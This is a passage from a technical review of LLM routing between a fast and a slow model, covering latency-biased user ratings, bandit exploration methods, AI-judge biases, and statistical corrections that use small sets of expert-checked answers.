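As with randomised delays, the operator can draw the explored model for each request or once for each user. Drawing per request spreads the poorer answers over everyone, but a conversation may switch models halfway through. Drawing per user avoids this, but the same people get the weaker model every time, and the ratings carry less information. If 50 people give five ratings each, and the correlation between ratings from one person is 0.2, the 250 ratings carry about as much information as 139 independent ones.

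Some requests, such as those about drug doses or a person's safety, should stay out of exploration. The operator has to exclude them before the router picks a model, using only the request, so that the exclusion removes the same kinds of requests for every model. If S's advantage is largest on medical questions, an experiment that leaves them out will understate its overall advantage.

Finally, the router should record each pick and the probability with which it made that pick. A later analysis can then give more weight to ratings of models that were unlikely to be picked. For example, a rating of a model that had a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 ratings.

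### Learning only from random picks

SLARouter, the router by Woisetschläger and colleagues, trains its predictor of user satisfaction only on ratings from exploration steps. In these steps, it picks one of its models with equal probability and, if the user gives a rating, adds it to the training data. It still counts ratings of its other choices in its running tally of dissatisfied users.

Learning only from ratings of randomly chosen models gives every model the same mix of easy and hard questions, so the strongest model doesn't look worse for getting the hard ones. But it discards most of the ratings and leaves a very small training set. At the experimental setting, SLARouter would explore about 750 of its first 100,000 requests. With ratings from 5% of users, it would learn from 37 of them, or about nine for each of four models.

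Woisetschläger and colleagues tested SLARouter with four models on eleven benchmarks, with a satisfaction target for each. Satisfaction averaged 70.7% across the benchmarks, against a target of 70%. SLARouter used 0.59 megajoules of energy, compared with 1.52 for always calling the largest model, which reached 74.9%. Another router, which assumed complete feedback, met its targets on only five benchmarks. All the routers received feedback on 20% of requests, at least four times the rate the paper gives for real services, because two of the other routers could not learn from less. In separate tests with sparser feedback, SLARouter's violations of the target dropped sharply once it had feedback on 90 of 1,800 planning problems in one test and 35 of 448 graduate-level science questions in another. All these tests used benchmark questions, with no users waiting for answers.

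The paper also expects real users to rate mostly when something has gone wrong, and proposes to compensate by weighting each model's positive ratings by its number of negative ratings divided by its number of positive ones. This keeps the predictor from forecasting dissatisfaction every time and preserves differences between requests, but it erases much of the average difference between models. If F has 60 positive and 40 negative ratings, each positive one gets a weight of 0.67, so the two kinds have equal total weight, as they also do for S, whatever its record. A predictor based only on which model had answered would then forecast 50% satisfaction for both, and the router would pick the cheaper one. Woisetschläger and colleagues leave learning from negatively biased feedback to future work.

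### New models and silent changes

A router must explore again whenever its models change. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that keeps the average cost per request under a ceiling and adjusts to such changes while it runs. When the operator adds a model, ParetoBandit sends it 20 requests unconditionally, then goes back to choosing models by the upper confidence bound rule. The forced requests are necessary because the new model's uncertainty bonus alone may not get it tried if the established models have solid records.

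In simulations, ParetoBandit adopted a good, cheap new model in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests. The model eventually received about 10% of requests under a loose budget and 4% under a tight one. When the new model was cheap but bad, the router rejected it in every run, using about 1% of the requests after its arrival for exploration.

ParetoBandit adapts to changes in existing models by giving old observations less weight, halving it about every 230 requests. The uncertainty bonus of an unused model also grows with the time since the router last picked it, up to about 14 times its usual size, so the router eventually tries the model again. Taberner-Miller tested this by lowering Mistral Large's scores by about 18% without changing its price. Under a medium budget, the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50%. After its quality was restored, its share rose only to 54% in the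 608 requests before the test ended, though average quality returned to 97.5% of its original level. Recovery is slower than the initial reaction because the router has to relearn the quality of a model it now uses less.

In these tests, ParetoBandit learned from scores that the AI model DeepSeek-R1 gave to every answer. If only 5% of users left ratings, its settings would end forced exploration and forget old data far too soon. Twenty forced requests would bring one rating on average, and in 36% of cases none. A memory of about 330 requests would contain about 17 ratings, shared among all the models. To collect 20 ratings of a new model, the operator would have to force about 400 requests. Taberner-Miller lists sparse human feedback as untested and says the forgetting rate would need retuning for it.

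ParetoBandit doesn't take latency into account. Its periodic retries of S would reveal higher ratings if S's servers became faster, but otherwise would keep producing the same 0.53 rating.

### When users do the exploring

Users often experiment on their own by regenerating an answer, trying another model from the menu, or comparing notes online. An operator might hope that this makes forced exploration unnecessary. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines this possibility in a mathematical model where each user makes several attempts in a row and can see the results of all earlier users. Unlike users with only one attempt, these users have a reason to explore, because what they learn from the first attempt can improve the next.

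If each attempt takes a little effort, there is still some chance that users give up on the better option for good, whatever their starting belief and whatever fixed number of attempts they consider. This holds whether users care about their total success, their best result or their worst one. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

The two-model example, again without a penalty for waiting, shows why. Suppose users estimate S's quality as (useful answers + 1) / (answers + 2), and F has a long record that keeps its estimate at 0.60. If S's first answer is useless, its estimate is 1/3. Even if a user with two attempts tried S first and got a useful answer, S's estimate would rise only to 2/4, or 0.50. F would still be the better choice for the last attempt, so the user has nothing to gain from starting with S. S's record therefore stays the same, and every later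 user makes the same decision.

A user with more attempts is harder to put off, because a longer run of successes could still change the ranking:

| Attempts per user | Useless answers in a row that shut S out | Chance that S starts this way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8% |

The size of the risk also matters. Banihashem and colleagues call failure typical because it can happen in every version of the problem, not because most runs fail. They prove a minimum chance of failure that shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but leave open how the actual chance changes. They also assume that users see the full history and update their beliefs perfectly, which few people do. Real users might explore more out of curiosity, or less because they don't know that another model exists.

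Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed in 2023 that when even a small fraction of people favour options whose quality is uncertain, the whole group benefits from what they find. An operator could use this by inviting volunteers to try less-used models, but volunteers may be more patient than other users. In both papers, the feedback is also an accurate sample of how good each option is. If the users who explore instead mark S down for its 20-second wait, everyone who consults their ratings inherits the bias.

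### Busy days and slow models

A router that changes its choices over time can also mistake the conditions of the moment for the quality of a model. Suppose for this part that F and S take equally long on their own, but that busy servers add 20 seconds to both on half the days. That lowers the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.30. The router happens to send 90% of requests to S on busy days and 90% to F on quiet days, with 1,000 rated requests on each kind of day:

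| Model | Busy days | Quiet days | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.30 (100 ratings) | 0.60 (900 ratings) | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| S | 0.50 (900 ratings) | 0.80 (100 ratings) | 0.53 | 0.65 |

S is 0.20 better on both kinds of day, but its plain average is lower because most of its ratings come from busy days. The weighted average divides each rating by the probability that the router picked that model on that day. This gives both kinds of day equal weight, so S has the higher average. The router should therefore record its selection probabilities. If it always sent half of its traffic to each model, plain averages would give the right result.

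*Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) presents a method for such settings called deconfounded Thompson sampling. The method models how each option performs under each condition, such as a day of the week, and draws random values for each option's average over the whole population of conditions. On Monday evening, it has plenty of data about Mondays but very little about Saturdays. An option that did badly on Monday could still be the best for the week, so the method keeps trying it.

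Qin and Russo simulated a week-long experiment with 100 users a day, in which the day affected the results. Their method, deconfounded Thompson sampling, found a nearly optimal option by the end of the week. A trial that gave every option an equal share throughout did too, but it gave more users poor options along the way. Ordinary Thompson sampling did badly, and so did an upper confidence bound rule with the same correction for the day. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, the method repeats its draw until two different options have come up and then picks one of them at random. With only two models, that rule would send half the traffic to each.

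Old records can help such a method start with better estimates. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao, 2025) corrects past observational data for hidden influences and then uses the corrected estimates as starting values. In simulations, including one built from real data on cardiovascular risk, this led to lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling for the same kind of problem.

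Neither method removes the effect of a model's own slowness. Qin and Russo assume that the choice of option doesn't influence the conditions. The day of the week satisfies this assumption, but S's 20-second wait results from choosing S. Treating the wait as another condition to control for wouldn't help, because the records contain no ratings of F after 20 seconds or of S after 2. Even server load can violate the assumption, since a router that sends more requests to S makes S's later users wait longer.

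If S again takes 18 seconds longer than F, its ratings in the table drop by 0.27 on both kinds of day. Its weighted average falls from 0.65 to 0.38, while F's stays at 0.45. The weighting still removes the effect of the busy days, but F is again ahead by 0.07.

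## Ignoring the ratings and checking answers instead

Since exploration can't remove latency bias, an operator might decide to ignore users' stated preferences. This could mean leaving ratings out of the router's reward, so that a thumbs-down no longer affects which model answers the next request. It could also mean overriding a user's explicit choice, for example by sending a request to S after the user has selected the fast model. The operator can drop the ratings without overriding users' choices, since a router can follow a user's speed setting and still learn about quality from other evidence.

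Ignoring the ratings removes the latency bias from the reward, but the router still needs some reward to learn from. The obvious replacement is a reward based on checked answers, because the graders don't have to wait for the answers they check.

### A hundred checks against a thousand ratings

Suppose an expert grades 100 answers from each model in the two-model example, without knowing how long any of them took. On average, the expert finds 60 of F's answers and 80 of S's useful. The standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100), or about 0.063, so S's lead of 0.20 is about 3.2 standard errors. With 1,000 user ratings per model, F leads by 0.07 with a standard error of 0.022, which is also about 3.2 standard errors, so the two methods give opposite rankings with about the same statistical confidence.

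They differ in bias, which the standard error doesn't include. The typical error of an estimate is √(bias² + standard error²), and more data reduces only the second term:

| Evidence for each model | Bias in S's lead | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checked answers | none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 checked answers | none | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 ratings | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
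| 1,000,000 ratings | 0.27 | 0.0007 | 0.27 |

Even six checked answers per model have a smaller typical error than any number of ratings. Six answers are still a weak basis for a decision, since they put S ahead 68% of the time and F ahead 13% of the time, with a tie otherwise. But 1,000 ratings per model put S ahead less than 0.1% of the time.

The operator can also collect checked answers by running both models on stored requests, so that no user waits 20 seconds for S or gets a poor answer from F. Using the same requests for both models can reduce the amount of grading. If S succeeds on every request where F does, grading both models' answers to 40 requests gives the same 3.2 standard errors as grading 100 separate answers from each.

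### When a small sample is not enough

Small differences in quality take a lot of checking. If F's quality is 0.60 and an expert needs ten minutes per answer, the work required to put S two standard errors ahead is:

| S's true lead | Checked answers per model | Expert time for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 13 hours |
| 0.05 | 750 | 250 hours |
| 0.02 | 4,800 | 1,600 hours |

The benefit also shrinks, because with a lead of 0.02 the better model gives only 20 more useful answers per 1,000 requests. These figures are for one type of request, and a router that keeps separate estimates for seven types needs seven times as many checks.

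Ratings can be better evidence than checked answers if waiting hardly affects them. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the extra 18 seconds lower S's rating by 0.018. Plentiful ratings would rank the models correctly whenever S's true lead is above 0.018. The operator would need over 1,200 checked answers per model to estimate the lead more accurately than the ratings do. But the operator needs randomised delays or some checked answers to find out that the bias is this small.

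### Choosing which answers to check

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a router that gets no user ratings and can obtain only a limited number of trustworthy grades. The router represents each request as a list of numbers, called features, and predicts each model's score from them. With 100,000 requests and a limit of 1,000 grades, it has one past request graded for every 100 that arrive. It picks the request whose features would add most to what it has learned, which favours kinds of request that have rarely been graded. A simpler router that always had the latest request graded could, in the worst case, keep choosing one kind of request and learn nothing about the rest.

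If each check covers every model's answer to the request, total regret is at most on the order of d × T/√m, where d is the number of features, T the number of requests and m the number of checks. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore halves this upper limit. Wei, Pal and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can make regret fall faster than 1/√m. If a check covers only the model that answered, the upper limit is √K times higher for K models. With four models it doubles, so the router needs four times as many checks to bring it back down.

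These results assume that a model's expected score is a weighted sum of the request's features and that grading errors average to zero. The router also needs a way to use grades that arrive late. Taberner-Miller's router, ParetoBandit, stores a request's features when it picks a model, so a grade that comes hours later can still update its estimates.

### Tests for code

Programs are among the easiest answers to check because a computer can run them. In *A Contextual Bandit for Cheap-vs-Expensive Code Generation*, a Stanford student project, Berlanga had a small local model write a program for each of 427 short Python tasks. The system kept the program if it passed the one test shown in the task, and otherwise called Qwen 3.7 Max, a stronger paid model. Hidden tests then scored the final program.

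This rule called the stronger model on 16.9% of tasks and reached a hidden-test pass rate of 95.8%, at about a quarter of the cost of calling that model every time. A learned router that used only the task's text scored 86.4%, though its settings also made it call the stronger model less often, on 7.4% of tasks.

Berlanga then tried the rule on 378 more tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger model. The small model alone solved 72.5%, Sonnet alone solved 82.3%, and the rule solved 82.5% at 23% of Sonnet's cost. Choosing the best model for each task with perfect hindsight would have solved 86.2%. Most of the 3.7-point gap between the rule and perfect hindsight presumably comes from programs that passed the first tests and then failed the fuller set.

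A router that picks its model in advance could use such test results as its reward. However, Berlanga's tasks came with tests, which most people who ask for code don't supply. Tests can also pass a program that is insecure or hard to maintain. Berlanga's rule also makes some users wait for the small model, the tests and then the stronger model, and Berlanga leaves that delay to future work.

### Expert graders

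Somebody has to read most other answers. Experts are expensive and make mistakes, though random mistakes do limited harm. If an expert misjudges 10% of answers, regardless of which model wrote them or whether they are useful, F's apparent quality is 0.58 and S's is 0.74. S's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, and the operator needs about 170 graded answers per model instead of 100 to be equally confident.

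Mistakes that favour one model are much more serious, so the expert shouldn't see which model wrote an answer or how long it took. The operator should also choose the answers at random, because if the expert grades only answers that users complained about, the sample depends partly on the users' impatience.

### AI judges

Another language model can grade the answers. Its grades should not depend on how long the user waited, and it costs far less than an expert. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five models as judges of paired answers. The best set-up cost about a tenth of a US cent per comparison and agreed with human preferences 71% of the time. All five models are old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

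*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the share of answers that a judge passes is generally a biased estimate of quality. Two rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of useful answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of useless answers that it rejects. For a model of quality q:

share passed = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

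If the judge treats both models alike, it still ranks them correctly. If it is more lenient with one of them, it may not:

| Judge | F | S |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of useful answers and 30% of useless ones from both models | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Passes 90% of useful answers from both, 60% of F's useless ones and 10% of S's | 0.78 | 0.74 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Two AI judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 measures a judge's skill, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. The judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. Both judges were more skilful on mathematics questions,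 where the two models were practically equal, but still put Gemma reliably behind, by about four points.

Biology was the worst case Fiedler presents in detail, so an operator shouldn't expect errors this large everywhere. But if a router learned from these judges, more grades would increase its confidence in the wrong model, just as more ratings from impatient users would.

Judges can also favour their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs met requirements that tests could verify. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program of its own as one written by an unrelated model. This was the highest ratio among the 12 judges, and most of the others were between 1 and 2.2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high average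 accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias towards one model.

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100 on medical conversations, where no test can check the answers. They had to measure this against a panel of judges, which can itself be wrong. *UDA* (2025) also compares judges with one another, and reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on a set of difficult prompts, so some models underrate themselves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that a model may score its own answers higher because they are better, and recommends comparing its scores with trusted reference judgements.

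A router's operator can avoid the most obvious conflict by choosing a judge from outside the model families the router uses. A panel of judges from several families also helps. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

Soumik found that format mattered more than authorship or position on the screen. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. The findings on length are harder to use because Soumik's figures show three judges favouring longer answers and one favouring shorter ones, but Soumik also writes in a summary that all of them preferred concise answers.

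If S reasons for longer and also writes longer, more heavily formatted answers, a judge with such preferences could favour those answers for their appearance. Switching from ratings to this judge would then replace a bias against S with a bias towards it.

### Retries and complaints

Users' behaviour could also replace ratings, without any grading. *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* treats a retry as a sign of dissatisfaction. In each round, its router chooses a request from the queue and a model to answer it. If the user accepts the answer, the request leaves the queue. Otherwise, it returns to the queue. The chance of acceptance is e^u / (1 + e^u), where u is the value of that model's answer for that request, so a value of 0 means a 50% chance. This is a contextual queueing bandit, because each choice affects both the length of the queue and what the router learns.

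The router usually chooses a model by Thompson sampling, but sometimes it sends a new request to the next model in a fixed rotation. The probability of using the rotation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. In a simulation with 14 models and 5,000 rounds, the router's queue ended up about one request longer than an ideal router's, while choosing models at random made the queue about 200 requests longer than the ideal.

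The simulated users, however, were not impatient. Their chance of accepting an answer depended on its benchmark score minus a charge for the model's cost, which real users don't normally see. The paper also uses real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, but because one model had answered all of them, that experiment tests only the order in which the system serves requests. The paper leaves the effects of latency and users' patience to future work.

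Impatience could plausibly cause retries too, and it wouldn't take much to mislead the router. Suppose half of the users who get a useless answer retry and nobody retries after a useful one. F's retry rate is then 20% and S's is 10%. If some of S's users also resubmit their request because it is taking too long, S looks worse than F once their share passes about 11%. At 15%, S's retry rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%.

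An operator can remove part of this error by recording when each retry happens, because a retry before the answer appears can't be a judgement of the answer. A retry just after the answer appears is ambiguous. Waiting could also reduce retries, if people who have just waited 20 seconds accept a mediocre answer to avoid waiting again. Tan and colleagues' experiment had too few regenerated answers to show which effect is larger, but an operator who already delays some answers at random could compare retry rates at each delay.

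Complaints and rephrased questions are more informative than a bare retry, but software has trouble finding them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training a model on the content of complaints improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

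### What a correctness check misses

A correct answer can still be unsuitable for the person who asked. It might be too technical for a beginner, too blunt for someone with bad news, or three pages long when the user wanted one line. Checking answers against a test or an answer key misses these problems, which a thumbs-down can reflect.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that checking answers can miss what users wanted. They looked at cases where a user complained about an answer and the same model tried again. An automatic scoring model scored the second answer higher 58% of the time when given the complaint, but only 25% of the time when given just the original request. Without the complaint, it had no information about what the user wanted, such as a label on an axis, and mostly scored the rejected answer higher. An expert who grades answers using only the stored requests lacks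 the same information.

Adding tone to an AI judge's instructions is only a partial remedy. In the medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues studied, judges showed more self-preference when judging communication than when judging accuracy.

An operator who drops ratings from the reward can still read them. Latency bias largely cancels out between two models that take equally long, so a difference in their ratings can point to a problem with tone or format that the checks missed. To compare F and S, the operator would need to combine the ratings with the answer checks.

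### Overriding the user's choice

An operator who leaves ratings out of the reward must still decide what the router should do when a user asks for a particular model or speed. The argument for overriding that choice is that users can't see some errors, such as a wrong drug dose. After checking enough answers, the operator may know that F gets dose questions wrong twice as often as S.

But the operator knows only averages, while the user knows whether the answer has to come within a minute, whether a pharmacist will confirm it, and whether the question was idle curiosity. The operator also has its own interests. If it may replace a fast model with a better one for the user's benefit, it may also replace an expensive model with a cheap one and give the same reason. People who discover that a setting doesn't work as described will stop relying on it.

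The operator has much less reason to override users' choices if it tells them what it knows. It could warn them that the fast model gets about 40% of questions like theirs wrong and the slow model about 20%. A user who still picks the fast model has made an informed choice. Overriding is easier to justify when the user may be in danger or when other people would bear the harm. The operator can then reasonably withdraw the fast option, provided it tells users instead of quietly substituting another model.

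For everything else, a manual override seems the best arrangement. The router picks a model by default, the user can change it, and the user's choice stands. If few people use the override, average quality drops only slightly. For example, if one in ten users switches from S to F, it drops from 0.80 to 0.78, and by less if they switch mainly for simple questions. The control can also be finer than a choice between two models. BaRP, the router by Wei and colleagues, can let each user, instead of the operator, set the balance between performance and cost.

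The router shouldn't treat these switches as evidence of quality, though. A user who leaves S for F may be tired of waiting, so counting the switch against S's answers would bring latency bias back into the reward.

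## Correcting ratings with a small set of checked answers

If an expert checks some of the answers that users have rated, the average gap between the expert's verdicts and the users' ratings shows how far off the ratings are. An operator can then correct all the other ratings by that amount.

### The simplest correction

For each model, the estimate is:

estimated quality = average of all ratings + average of (checked quality − rating) over the checked answers

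Suppose each model in the two-model example has 10,000 ratings, and an expert checks 100 of the rated answers from each, chosen at random. Suppose also that no user gives a thumbs-up to a useless answer, so the wait only turns deserved thumbs-up into thumbs-down. On average, S's 100 checked answers divide like this:

| Expert's verdict | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 53 | 27 |
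| Useless | 0 | 20 |

Checked quality is 1 higher than the rating for the 27 useful answers that got a thumbs-down, and the two are equal for the rest. The correction is therefore 0.27, which raises S from 0.53 to 0.80. Users and the expert agree on all of F's answers, so F stays at 0.60.

With N ratings and a much smaller number n of checks, the standard error is √(variance of the ratings/N + variance of the gaps/n). For S, that is √(0.53 × 0.47/10,000 + 0.27 × 0.73/100), or about 0.045. For F, it is about 0.005. S's lead of 0.20 is about 4.5 standard errors. The same checks without the ratings would give 3.2. Without ratings, the expert would have to check about 200 answers per model to do as well.

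All of that gain comes from F. S's ratings are wrong so often that adding them makes S's own estimate slightly worse, since 100 checks alone have a standard error of 0.040. The operator can fix this by giving the ratings only partial weight:

estimated quality = average checked quality + k × (average of all ratings − average rating of the checked answers)

Setting k to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the ratings. When ratings are plentiful, the best k is the difference in checked quality between answers with a thumbs-up and answers with a thumbs-down. For S, all thumbs-up answers and 27 of every 47 thumbs-down answers are useful, so k is 1 − 0.57, or 0.43. This lowers the standard error for S to 0.034. Reaching that level without ratings would take 139 checks.

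The correction works even if nobody knows why users and the expert disagree. It removes the effect of waiting from the ratings, so the operator can subtract its own penalty per second without counting the delay twice. But if the expert grades only correctness, it also removes complaints about tone.

### Who evaluates the answer as a treatment

One correction per model is enough to decide which model is better overall. But a router has to choose a model for each request, and the error in the ratings may differ between requests. *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate correction for each request from its content.

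Their router chooses between a premium model and a cheaper one. It learns from two sets of labels that measure how much better the premium model's answer is. A small set has scores from experts or a trusted grading procedure. A much larger set has only preferences, recorded as 1 if the premium answer wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. For any request, the shift is the expected trusted score minus the expected preference. In the two-model example, S leads by 0.20 in the expert's scores and trails by 0.07 in the ratings, so the average shift is 0.27.

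If the shift were known, the operator could add it to every preference and train an ordinary predictor on both sets together. But a request normally has only one kind of label, so nobody observes its shift directly. Medical trials have the same difficulty, because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo. Zhang and colleagues treat the request as the patient, an expert's check as the drug, and a preference as the placebo. The shift is then the average effect of replacing a preference with an expert's check on requests of a given kind, which statisticians call a conditional average treatment effect. They prove that the two sets of labels fit the standard mathematical model of such a trial, so existing methods for estimating treatment effects apply.

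It uses two of them. The R-learner first predicts each request's label without using the information about who supplied it, and predicts the chance that a request like it gets an expert check. It then finds the shift that best fits this relation:

label − predicted label ≈ (1 if checked, 0 if not, minus the predicted chance of a check) × shift

If experts check 10% of requests and the shift is 0.27, checked labels should average 0.243 above the prediction and preferences 0.027 below it.

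The DR-learner trains one predictor for expert labels and another for preferences, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. It then corrects the difference using the predictors' errors on actual labels, dividing each error by the chance of getting that kind of label. Suppose the expert predictor is 0.05 too low for some kind of request, and experts check a tenth of those requests. Each checked request adds 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 to the correction on average, and the unchecked ones add nothing, so the average over all the requests rises by 0.05. The method is called doubly robust (DR) because it gives the right answer in the long run if either the label predictors or the estimated chances of a check are right.

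After correcting the preferences and training its final predictor, the router sends a request to the premium model if the predicted gain exceeds the operator's charge for the extra cost.

### What Meta-Router needs

Nothing except the request may influence both whether an expert checks it and what label it gets. An operator who sends complaints to the expert violates this condition. Taking most checks from the night, when servers are fast, also violates it, because the wait affects users' ratings but doesn't appear in the text of the request.

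The two sets must also cover the same kinds of request. If experts check only questions with clear answers and users rate only open-ended ones, the data provide no basis for correcting the ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest using preferences only where the two sets overlap, but leave this to future work.

Their preferences compare both models' answers to the same request, whereas a thumbs-up rates only one answer. An operator who collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could estimate a separate shift for each model by comparing experts' and users' verdicts on that model's answers.

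### Tests on medical, legal and financial questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. The premium model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper one was Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini labelled the answers in place of users and physicians. It produced the trusted scores by applying the physicians' criteria, and the preferences by comparing the two answers without those criteria. Preferences could range from −1 to 1, and they exceeded the trusted scores by about 0.47 on average, so they overstated Gemini's advantage.

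In each of 200 runs, the researchers set aside 500 requests for testing and provided trusted scores for 100, 500 or 1,000 of the rest, leaving only preferences for the others. Meta-Router chose models better than routers trained on the trusted scores alone, the preferences alone or an uncorrected mixture of the two, and its advantage was clearest when trusted scores were scarce. The router trained on the mixture did little better than random assignment, even with many trusted scores.

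Subtracting one average error from all the preferences did about as well as leaving them uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error varies between requests. But they compared routers that send the same share of requests to Gemini, so only the choice of requests matters. Adding the same amount to every preference can't change how a router trained on preferences ranks requests. The result therefore isn't evidence against using this simple correction to decide whether S or F is better overall.

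The results also depended on the choice of method and the scale of the scores. With a different learning algorithm, the R-learner did best throughout. On 676 legal and financial questions from a second benchmark, PRBench, with only 50 to 150 trusted scores, the DR-learner did best and the R-learner had no clear advantage. When the researchers didn't first put trusted scores and preferences on a similar scale, Meta-Router was no longer clearly better than using the trusted scores alone. An operator who combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with marks out of ten would also need to put them on a similar scale first.

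### Subtracting the error during training

An operator can apply the simplest correction to a whole training objective instead of an average. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models trained on preferences between pairs of answers, where most of the preferences come from an AI judge. The training loss measures how badly a model fits those preferences. The method calculates the loss twice on a small set that humans have also labelled, once with the judge's labels and once with the humans', and subtracts the difference from the loss on the full set. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that resemble the rest of the data.

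In the main tests, the researchers reversed 40% of the preferences at random and then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the data. In a further test, a small model played the judge and a larger one played the human. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Task | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
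| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from the small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three results provide little evidence about latency bias, because random reversals don't favour either answer, whereas waiting consistently lowers the slower model's ratings. The last row is closer to the problem a router faces, and there the correction closed about 60% of the gap.

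According to Xia and colleagues, the part of the error that comes from the human-labelled set is at most proportional to √(disagreement rate/number of human labels). If the cheap labels disagree with the human ones a quarter as often, a quarter as many human labels give the same bound. A second version of their method, which estimates preferences directly, also improved when they gave the human labels extra weight. Its win rate on summaries rose from 71.7% to 77.6%. The partial weight k in the simplest correction has a similar purpose.

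The method needs both labels on the same answers. An AI judge can label any stored answer, but a user can't go back and experience the wait. A router's operator therefore has to choose the answers to check from those that users have already rated.

### Choosing what to check

In the two-model example, checking F's answers is largely wasted effort because users already rate them accurately. If the expert checked 20 answers from F and 180 from S instead of 100 from each, the standard error of S's lead would fall from 0.045 to 0.034. The operator would need a small first round of checks to learn that users rate F accurately. Even if the expert checked 20 of F's answers and never disagreed with the users, users could still be wrong about up to 14% of F's answers.

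Choosing more of one kind of request can stop errors from cancelling, though. Suppose an AI judge overrates S by 0.10 on code and underrates it by 0.10 on writing. If half the requests are code and half are writing, the errors cancel. If the operator picks 80% code because those comparisons look more informative, the judge overrates S by 0.06 on average. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, for an operator who has a separate sample of human labels and must choose which further comparisons to give to an AI judge.

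A comparison can seem to reveal human preferences when the judge's verdict mostly reflects the judge's own biases. Du and colleagues' method estimates how much each comparison would reveal about human preferences after accounting for those biases. It prioritizes information that would change which answers the final system prefers.

They tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges, using between 32 and 512 human labels and between 256 and 1,024 judge labels. It reduced average regret by 29% compared with an otherwise identical method that ignored the judges' habits when choosing. They measured regret against a reference model fitted to earlier human votes. The method barely improved predictions of new human votes, getting 58.27% correct, compared with 58.21% for the otherwise identical method and 58.22% for choosing comparisons at random.

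The method also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which the researchers did not count in those budgets. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, the new method did worse than the simpler one when it had few earlier comparisons to learn from, about the same when it had as many earlier comparisons as new labels, and better when it had twice as many. A random sample is therefore safer for an operator who is just starting to check answers.

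### Predicting the results of models not chosen

Checked answers from benchmarks or old logs can also help a router learn about models it didn't pick. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, train a predictor on such records. After each choice, the router receives the actual reward for the chosen model and predicted rewards, called surrogate rewards, for some related models. It subtracts a running estimate of each model's prediction error from that model's predicted reward, then divides the result by the chance that the prediction would have been available in that round.

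If the predictions are accurate enough, the router needs less exploration. In the theory, K models with m surrogate rewards per round are about as hard to learn as K/(m + 1) models without them, so 12 models with three surrogates are about as hard to learn as three models with none. Poor predictions can make the router worse. A safer version runs two learners, one with surrogates and one with only actual rewards, and shifts weight towards whichever does better.

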